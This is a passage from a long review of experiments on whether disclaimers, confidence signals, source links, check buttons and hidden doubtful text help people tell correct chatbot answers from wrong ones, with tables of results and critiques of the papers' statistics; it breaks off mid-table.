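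One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer at the end that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that only implied the answer. For the logic questions, it gave reasons for an option without naming the option, and for the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

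The table gives the results. For the jars, Bo and colleagues counted people as following the advice if they moved far enough toward it, and tried three thresholds for this "weight of advice". An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from unchanged advice.

| Task | Measure | Unchanged advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Followed good advice | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
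| Logic | Rejected bad advice | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Logic | Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, weight over 0.01 | Followed good advice | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Jars, weight over 0.01 | Rejected bad advice | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| Jars, weight over 0.01 | Ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Jars, weight over 0.5 | Followed good advice | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
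| Jars, weight over 0.5 | Rejected bad advice | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| Jars, weight over 0.5 | Ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars, weight over 0.99 | Followed good advice | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Jars, weight over 0.99 | Rejected bad advice | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Jars, weight over 0.99 | Ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

(The fall from 0.80 to 0.45 has a printed p-value of 0.17, which looks too high for such a large change and may be a misprint.)

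On the logic questions, people who saw unchanged advice followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, so they were hardly selective. With the disclaimer, they followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad. The disclaimer was the only one of the three measures that significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting and implied answers also led people to reject more bad advice, but the estimates suggest that they rejected more good advice too.

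The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars at any threshold. The estimates all favor it, but at the two higher thresholds people followed both good and bad advice less. That looks more like general caution than like the result for logic.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have used it as a shortcut and others may have ignored it. Another possible reason is that people could check an argument by rereading the logic passage, but couldn't check a jar estimate by counting, because some beans were hidden behind others. Participants were not supposed to use outside sources, so "verify" could only mean thinking again.

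The result for logic is fragile. Neither the increase in following good advice nor the decrease in following bad advice was significant by itself (p = 0.2 and 0.05). The ratio was significant (p = 0.04), but the paper compares twelve ratios, and one significant result among twelve could easily occur by chance. The tests also appear to be one-sided. None of the 36 reported p-values is above 0.5, and two-sided tests would produce many above 0.5 where there is no effect. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.08 for the ratio, which is above the usual threshold. There were only two logic questions, so the effect may depend on those two.

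Better discernment did not clearly lead to better answers, as no intervention made a significant difference to accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right before the AI's advice and 46% after it. They could have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time they or the AI had it.

### Feeling surer after a wrong decision

People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they decided correctly (p = 0.02 across all groups). This is the opposite of what we would expect if they sensed when they were making a mistake. When each group was analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for people who saw highlighting.

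The disclaimer again did best on the logic questions. Among people who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good (p = 0.04). For the jars, only the implied answers made confidence rise significantly more after right decisions than after wrong ones.

People's own reports may not show whether a warning has helped them. Zhou and colleagues found that, after seeing their risk cards, people who did better on two questions about AI became more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, while people who like effortful thinking less became less confident. These changes don't show that the cards helped the first group or hurt the second, because nobody in the study made a decision that could turn out right or wrong. Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since Bo's participants felt surer after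 their mistakes.

### How later papers describe the result

Other researchers who cite this experiment often omit the disclaimer's success on the logic task. Neither Blanchard and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report that the disclaimer improved the ratio, probably because the abstract of Bo's paper doesn't mention it either.

The disclaimer changed what people did on the logic task but did not significantly lower their ratings of the advice's accuracy. These results point away from the conclusion of Blanchard and colleagues, who present the experiment as the most direct evidence that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior".

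Puppart and Aru (2025) make the opposite mistake in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They cite Bo and colleagues as showing that disclaimers reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but don't mention that this was true of only one task. A reader could therefore conclude that disclaimers improve discernment or that they don't, depending on which paper she read.

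### Lessons that make people doubt good advice

Puppart and Aru's experiment was much like the invented example. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school eight math puzzles with answers ChatGPT had actually given, four right and four wrong. About half the students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, with screenshots of fabrications and other errors. The rest read only a general introduction.

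| | General introduction | Lesson on limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 49% |
| Ratio | 1.45 | 1.30 |

The drop in how often people followed correct advice was statistically significant, but the drop for wrong advice was not. If these rates held for an assistant that was right nine times in ten, the lesson would stop people from following about 7 wrong answers and about 160 correct ones for every thousand answers given.

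Puppart and Aru find this puzzling, because a general aversion to ChatGPT should have reduced reliance on both correct and wrong advice. It may well have done so. With 36 students, the results for wrong advice are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. That range includes a fall as large as the one for correct advice. The experiment gives some evidence that the lesson made students more suspicious, but it can't show that they became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

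In a larger experiment, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of Doubt*) tested whether lessons about generative AI help people recognize false news. In November 2023, they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how someone could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to invent a news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make art, such as a poem about a car made of potatoes. The third group watched nothing.

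Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI. People who had seen the disinformation video called more items fake than people who had seen no video. The odds ratio was 1.16, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering "fake" to about 54%. The increase did not differ significantly between genuine and false news. Many viewers of that video wrote that it had scared them and that they didn't know "what to believe anymore".

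People did not get better at telling true items from false ones. The average d′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video. The paper reports 0.52 for the art video, but with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38, so the correct figure is probably about 0.20. The differences were not significant. The average d′ for all participants was 0.15, which corresponds to being right about 53% of the time on an even mix of true and false items, compared with 50% for guessing.

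The evidence for greater suspicion is weaker than the title suggests. The significant result comes from an analysis that treats all 7,000 or so answers as independent, although each person gave eight. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person for the tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117). The finding that the video did not noticeably help people is firmer. The video offered no tips for recognizing false news and was about people who use AI to deceive, so the study provides little evidence about how a notice affects someone reading a chatbot's answer.

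A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop in which they judged a chatbot's answers and revised their questions to it. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed.

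Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the poor questions, compared with 67% for pupils without the workshop, and 74% of the good ones, compared with 79%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After accepting a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Rejecting a good question lowered the scores of pupils without the workshop but not of those with it, presumably because workshop pupils could write a decent question themselves.

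However, the improvement in telling good questions from poor ones was not statistically significant (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28, p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues also had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the workshop pupils may already have been better at science. And a poor question mostly produces a vague or incomplete answer, which is easier to notice than an invented date.

### What would settle the question

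These results seem to conflict with the rating experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which a notice lowered the scores of false answers but not of true ones. One explanation is that people doubt selectively only when they have some basis for telling true answers from false ones. Nahar's participants rated grossly false answers well below true ones even without a notice, so they evidently knew something about the subjects. The Canadians could hardly tell genuine news from false news, so more suspicion could only make them answer "fake" more often. Bo's two tasks also fit this explanation. The Estonian puzzles fit it less well, since students could in principle have worked out the answers.

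Nahar's participants also rated answers rather than acting on them, so it is still an open question whether warnings help people tell false answers from true ones or only make them doubt all answers more.

A decisive experiment would give people an assistant that is right about 90% of the time, show the usual notice to a random half, and record how often people in each group end up following correct answers and wrong answers. The notice improves discernment if people follow clearly fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones. The drop for correct answers must be very small because they are nine times as common. If following falls from 60% to 45% for wrong answers, people follow 15 fewer wrong answers per thousand answers given, but a fall of only two percentage points for correct answers means they also follow 18 fewer correct ones.

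Showing that a warning doesn't reduce reliance on correct answers takes far more data than showing that it reduces reliance on wrong ones. About 170 wrong answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 60% to 45%, but ruling out a two-point fall on correct answers would take about 5,000 correct answers per group. Bo's experiment had only about 170 logic decisions per group, counting good and bad advice together. Researchers would also need to record who checked the answers, because doubting a correct answer does little harm if the person then confirms it.

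## The view that checking should be made easier instead

Some researchers would rather make answers easier to check than make people more suspicious of assistants in general.

People need to know which answers are worth checking, and they need a quick way to check them. A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" provides neither. A signal tied to one answer could help people decide whether to check it, and a link to the right paragraph could help them check it faster. The less time a check takes, the more worthwhile it is, even when an error is less likely. If the tenant's assistant had shown the relevant sentence of the law next to its "two weeks", she could have seen the mistake whatever her opinion of AI.

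This approach works only if people use the check and the check is sound.

### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually explain their answers, and many now link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether either helps people catch errors. (Kim also led the earlier experiment with "I'm not sure".)

In one study, 16 people first answered questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the person ended up agreeing with it. Participants then repeated the tasks with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", but gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Checking sources looked more useful. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

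In the main experiment, 308 US participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

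The last column of the table is a projection. It applies the same rates to an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

| Reply contained | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Questions answered correctly | Projected, assistant 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
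| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to follow wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to follow right ones. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), which is evidence that sources helped people tell the two apart and didn't just make them more cautious.

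The improvement started from a low level. Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because their own hunches on these questions were usually wrong. With sources alone, they still followed 68% of the wrong answers and did only slightly better overall than chance.

The projection also changes the ranking. If Theta had been right nine times in ten, explanations would have helped more than sources, because people would have had many more right answers to accept. Replies with both would have helped most. People might treat a more reliable assistant differently, but the calculation is a reason not to remove explanations just because they increase over-reliance.

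Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and overall, participants opened at least one for 26% of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had links but didn't open them, and about 20% if they had no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so these differences probably overstate the benefit of opening one.

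Even so, 63% of those who opened a source for a wrong answer got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues judged the linked pages mostly accurate. But they found the links for each wrong answer by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why that answer was correct, so some pages may have made the error look reasonable.

Contradictions within an explanation were another clue. The wrong reply about Brazil answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of the continent's people in Brazil. People followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction like this and 83% when it did not. Only three questions had such explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the gap. Most people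 still followed these answers, so a tool that pointed out contradictions might help.

Sources can also reassure people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got links found for other people's questions.

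Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even irrelevant links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This advantage disappeared when people inspected the irrelevant links. They then gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

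Participants inspected a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. The study counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as an inspection, so participants must have read the sources even less often.

These findings are compatible with Kim's. In her experiment too, links made people more confident in their answers whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though fewer people followed Theta. Ding and colleagues measured trust but did not score the answers for accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust led anyone to accept a false answer. It does show that a company could increase trust by adding links that have nothing to do with the answer.

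### Putting the evidence in front of people

If people seldom open links, an assistant could show them the linked content. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 people, using a design similar to that of the experiment Nahar had led on ChatGPT's notice. Participants rated the accuracy of three true, three slightly false and three grossly false answers. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results. A third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of what they found.

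| What people had | True answers | Slightly false answers | Grossly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered the ratings of false answers but not of true ones, and people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. The gap between ratings of true and slightly false answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with the screenshots and 0.74 with people's own searches. In the earlier experiment, the notice widened that gap by only 0.18 points. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that search results help people tell true answers from false ones more than a notice does.

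However, the conditions favored checking. About nine in ten search results contained a correct answer, and the questions came from a collection about common misconceptions, which many web pages correct, whereas an obscure date might not appear on any page. As in Nahar's first experiment, everyone also had to judge accuracy, and people in the third group could not choose whether to search.

Participants who had search results rated the language model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 among those who saw only its answers. Nahar and colleagues call this a dilemma for developers, since a feature that helps users catch errors also leads them to rate the product lower.

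A second AI system might provide an even quicker check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted additional AI tools were more likely to answer correctly, while ordinary web searching did not predict accuracy. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers, so another assistant was not especially likely to repeat them. When a model gets a fact wrong because that fact hardly appears in its training text, another model trained on similar text may well get it wrong too.

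### A button that checks the answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a check built into the chatbot. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

The assistant was either more or less conversational. One group of participants had no way to check the answer, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third could click a button to find out whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it before continuing.

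People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its chatty manner, which they say made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic" to the assistant. This is the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

McVerry reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a check button, and that nearly half of participants clicked it when it was optional. People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click, which would exaggerate the optional button's effect. That can't explain any effect of the compulsory button, because everyone in that group had to click.

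The icon is the closest thing in this experiment to the notices on commercial assistants, so its failure is further evidence that general warnings do little. The result for the buttons is harder to apply because every answer was false and the researchers knew it, so the check could always give the right verdict. A company would need a way to determine whether each answer was true, probably by using another language model to search the web. The experiment also can't show whether people would trust a true answer again once the button had confirmed it, which is supposed to be the main advantage of checking over doubt.

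### Signals of how sure the model is

People won't press a button to check every answer, so they need some way to choose which ones to check. The probability a model assigns to its answer is often a useful guide, but users normally see only the wording, which may sound just as sure when the probability is 46% as when it is 95%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between how often models are right and how often people think they are. In the study, 301 people read answers from three models and estimated the probability that each was correct. The questions were hard for people without special knowledge, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

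People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Their judgments were worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. People rated an answer as more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the probability of a correct answer more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

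Wording matched to the model's internal confidence shows people which answers to check, unlike the randomly placed doubt in Kim's earlier experiment. But it works only as well as that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the small model that Kazei tested, average word probabilities were nearly the same for both, so wording based on them would have helped readers very little.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start the drug at five times the correct dose. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot, when they did the research.

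The screenshot had no indicator or one of five. Three showed confidence, as a short label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed source icons, either alone or with a sentence implying high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before they knew which answers were right, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same amount. The researchers had assigned the marks regardless of whether the answer was right, and the two effects seemed to add up. If every right answer had been marked as high confidence and every wrong one as low confidence, the gap between right and wrong answers would therefore have grown from about 0.15 points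 to about 0.3, which is still small for a signal that is always correct.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. This is weak evidence against indicators, because someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of whether it is. Users mostly need help before they find out, and many never do. A more serious problem is that the indicators had only small effects before participants learned whether the answer was correct.

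This result may partly reflect the study's design. Each person saw a single screenshot, had no decision to make and could not compare an answer marked 85% with one marked 30%. Steyvers and colleagues asked directly for a probability and showed people many answers, which would make differences in wording easier to notice. Someone who uses an assistant every day might learn to notice its signals or begin to overlook them.

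Trust also fell more, on average, after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious signals may be preferable. But a company that took this advice too far would mark most answers as doubtful, turning the signal into another general warning.

### Describing where a system fails

The maker of an AI assistant could also tell users which kinds of question the assistant tends to get wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) sets out three principles for such descriptions. They should tell people when to distrust the AI and how to correct it, be short enough to remember, and cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences.

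A description for the tenant might read, "On housing law, this assistant often gives the rule for another country. Check that the source names your country." She would then know when to check an answer and what to look for.

The review by Blanchard and colleagues found some evidence that such descriptions work, but no later experiment seems to have tested them with a general-purpose assistant, where they would be harder to write. A system that sorts bird photographs may confuse the same two species for years, whereas an assistant answers questions on almost anything, and the company may replace the model within months. A description that was accurate for the old model could then lead people to check the wrong answers.

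OpenAI's guide for teenagers includes such a description, but it is probably too broad to meet the first principle, because a great many questions involve the specific details it warns about. The assistant could show a narrower version only when someone asks a risky kind of question, so that nobody would have to remember it.

### Hiding the doubtful parts

If software can identify a doubtful passage, it could remove the passage instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared these two options in a study of 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Participants imagined that they were journalists and read four ChatGPT biographies of little-known people, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could use a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

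One group read the original text. Others read a version that highlighted the false parts in orange or one that highlighted the true parts in blue. A fourth version replaced the false parts with "[..]", and a fifth replaced them with vaguer wording. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Trust in the system, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia link |
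|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the false parts or making them vague significantly raised trust compared with all three other versions. People also judged more statements correctly with these versions than with the false parts highlighted, but the improvement over the original text was not statistically significant. The low figures for highlighting are surprising because the orange marks covered exactly the false facts. Some participants may have relied on the marks instead of opening Wikipedia and then misread them, though the difference in how often people opened the link was not significant.

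In this experiment, the extra trust was deserved. The edited biographies were more accurate because human reviewers had already labeled every fact as true or false. The test also favored removal, since only the true facts remained in the text and participants could judge a statement just by looking for it there.

Real software would miss some false facts and remove some true ones. Suppose a biography has 15 false facts and 19 true ones, and a detector removes 12 of the false facts and two of the true ones. Of the 20 facts left, three are false, so a reader who believes every word takes in three false facts. If she had read the original and believed only half of the false facts, she would have taken in seven or eight. With a detector this good, hiding the facts it flags would help her, even though it made her too trusting.

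A weaker detector could leave many errors in a text that looks already checked. Deleting sentences can also mislead readers. If a biography mentions a criminal conviction and the detector wrongly deletes the sentence about the successful appeal, every remaining sentence is true but the reader gets a false impression. Vague wording can also be false, as "another country" would be if the man never left his own.

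Do and Geyer warn against applying their result to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest letting readers see the hidden text by hovering over the gap. That would preserve the information, but companies have a commercial reason to leave it out. Hiding doubtful passages made people trust the system more, whereas the search results in Nahar's experiment lowered people's opinion of the model.

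### Checks that go unused, mislead or get misread

The most obvious objection is that people won't use the tools. The share who did varied widely between these experiments.

| Study | Check available | How often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source link | 26% of answers |
| Liao and Sundar | Clicking an optional button | Nearly half of participants |
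| Do and Geyer | Opening a Wikipedia link | 37% to 60% of biographies, depending on the version |

The two higher rates come from experiments that gave people more reason to check. Do and Geyer asked participants to judge whether a particular statement was true and told them to imagine that mistakes would harm their professional reputation. Liao and Sundar showed a button to people who thought they were testing a new product, and each person had only one answer to check. A person with forty answers to read in a day would probably behave more like Ding's participants. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues valued sources highly but admitted they might not open them when in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim.

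Copilot may have given West Midlands Police links to its sources, which would have been an easy way to check its answer. If so, the links evidently didn't lead anyone to notice that the West Ham match was invented.

A source that people open may itself be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes growing concern that propagandists flood the web with material for AI systems to retrieve, and cites evidence that Russian disinformation has reached Western assistants this way. Checking the source would then seem to confirm the false answer, because the link works and the page agrees with it. One of Warren's interviewees had instead followed links from an assistant to websites that didn't exist, which revealed the problem.

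If an assistant marks some passages as doubtful, readers may assume the unmarked ones have been verified, even where the software missed an error. That may be why one of the displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* made people check less. Marks can also discourage people from relying on correct material, as Bo's highlighting of improbable words seems to have done.

Even a plain percentage is ambiguous. Warren's eight interviewees, all under 30, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't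 need to do that".

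## Whether laboratory findings hold in everyday use

Most of the evidence on warnings comes from experiments whose conditions differ from everyday use. Researchers usually plant false answers, often to half the questions, whereas current assistants get far fewer ordinary questions wrong. Participants answer the researchers' questions rather than their own, so they lose at most a small bonus if they make a mistake. Most experiments last a single session, which is too short for people to stop noticing a warning or to learn where an assistant tends to fail.

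Differences between experiments and everyday use could bias the results in either direction. Someone answering a hypothetical question about rent has less reason to look up the law than a tenant with a real dispute, so experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. But many experiments ask people to rate each answer, which encourages doubt and may lead the experiments to understate over-reliance.

A few recent experiments come closer to ordinary use by having people discuss subjects that matter to them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed real disputes from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some people saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, while others saw no banner or one that only identified it as AI. The warnings changed how people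 viewed the chatbot, but not how much it influenced whether they felt they were in the right or meant to repair the relationship. This chatbot flattered people rather than inventing facts, but the result suggests that warnings can fail to change a chatbot's influence even when the subject matters to the user.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports another experiment, which covered 736 decisions by 46 doctors. The invitations did not warn the doctors that some of the model's answers and citations would be wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led them into errors.

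### Questions and objections in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations that people had for their own purposes. They took 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of several assistants shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to make available. The newest conversations are from October 2025.

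A language model labeled a user's message as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, for example with "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed a correction. Users who carried on without doing either counted as accepting the answer. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the exchanges, mostly because the assistant had made no checkable claim or the user had not responded to it.

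Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 exchanges (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher.

People seem to express more doubt in everyday use than the laboratory studies would lead us to expect, but most of it didn't involve consulting another source. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the system that produced the claim, so the question is better evidence of skepticism than of verification.

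The wording of the answers was only weakly associated with what users did next. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. After answers with a disclaimer, these ratios were 47% and 67% higher. Refusals had the strongest association, with the ratio of challenging to accepting roughly twice as high.

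The figures for disclaimers may not show that warnings work, because an assistant may add disclaimers mainly to medical or legal answers, which users might question anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of the first message, but not for how much the answer mattered to the user. When they used all these features of the answers together to predict users' reactions, the predictions scored 0.551, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation scored slightly better, at 0.592.

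Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that users often see faulty code fail when they run it, but get no error message for an invented date.

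When users asked where a claim came from, they often had little to check. Almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the word search used to find these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time in a small sample, and the collections don't preserve everything users saw on screen.

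Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were false, so the records can't show whether people relied on false ones. A user who accepted an answer may have checked it in another window, and one who challenged it may have been mistaken. The study also leaves out anyone who read an answer and typed nothing more, as the tenant might have done. People who share conversations publicly may choose the ones in which the assistant made mistakes, which would raise the rate of challenges. Because the researchers didn't vary the notice on the screen, they can't estimate its effect.

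When users check a model's answers more often, that doesn't necessarily mean the model makes more errors. In WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of answers from an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a late 2024 version of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The two models probably had different users and tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of which one people should have doubted more.

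### How people work with a faulty assistant

An experiment can record more of what people do. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 participants from two universities used a GPT-4 chatbot for three tasks of a kind people bring to assistants. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

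The researchers planted errors in all three tasks. They gave the chatbot a wrong ranking to defend, 11 altered facts for the summary and 20 false details for the trip, such as incorrect admission prices. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll and paste. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot.

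Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and five patterns emerged:

- People who relied too much on the chatbot for the trip pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterward.
- Careful participants read the task before turning to the chatbot. One said he or she "had a rough outline in my mind".
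- When ranking items, over-reliant participants went back to the chatbot for each one. Others read its answer, then finished the ranking themselves.
- In the summary task, over-reliant participants scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while careful ones changed particular words.
- Nine over-reliant participants paused, questioned the chatbot's ranking, and then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern complicates the evidence from real conversations. Participants asked the chatbot questions like "But there is no air on the moon?", which Biswas and Lin would count as checking or challenging. Here, such questions were a sign of over-reliance, because people took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the error. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". However, the researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its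 false claims, and an ordinary assistant might have corrected itself.

The link between pasting and over-reliance results partly from how over-reliance was measured. Someone who pastes more of a faulty travel plan will have more of its errors in the finished work, however carefully they read the plan. The researchers also limited the tasks to 15 minutes so that participants would need the chatbot's help, so some of the copying may have been a sensible way to finish on time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a reliable detector from these patterns.

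Still, their method records what people do between doubting an answer and deciding whether to use it, which most studies of warnings don't. Researchers could use these records to see whether people who read a warning edit more of the text they paste, even if the same number of errors remain.

### Good models, poor results

Experiments can also mislead by testing a model without its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants decided what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National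 Health Service website.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition much less often.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
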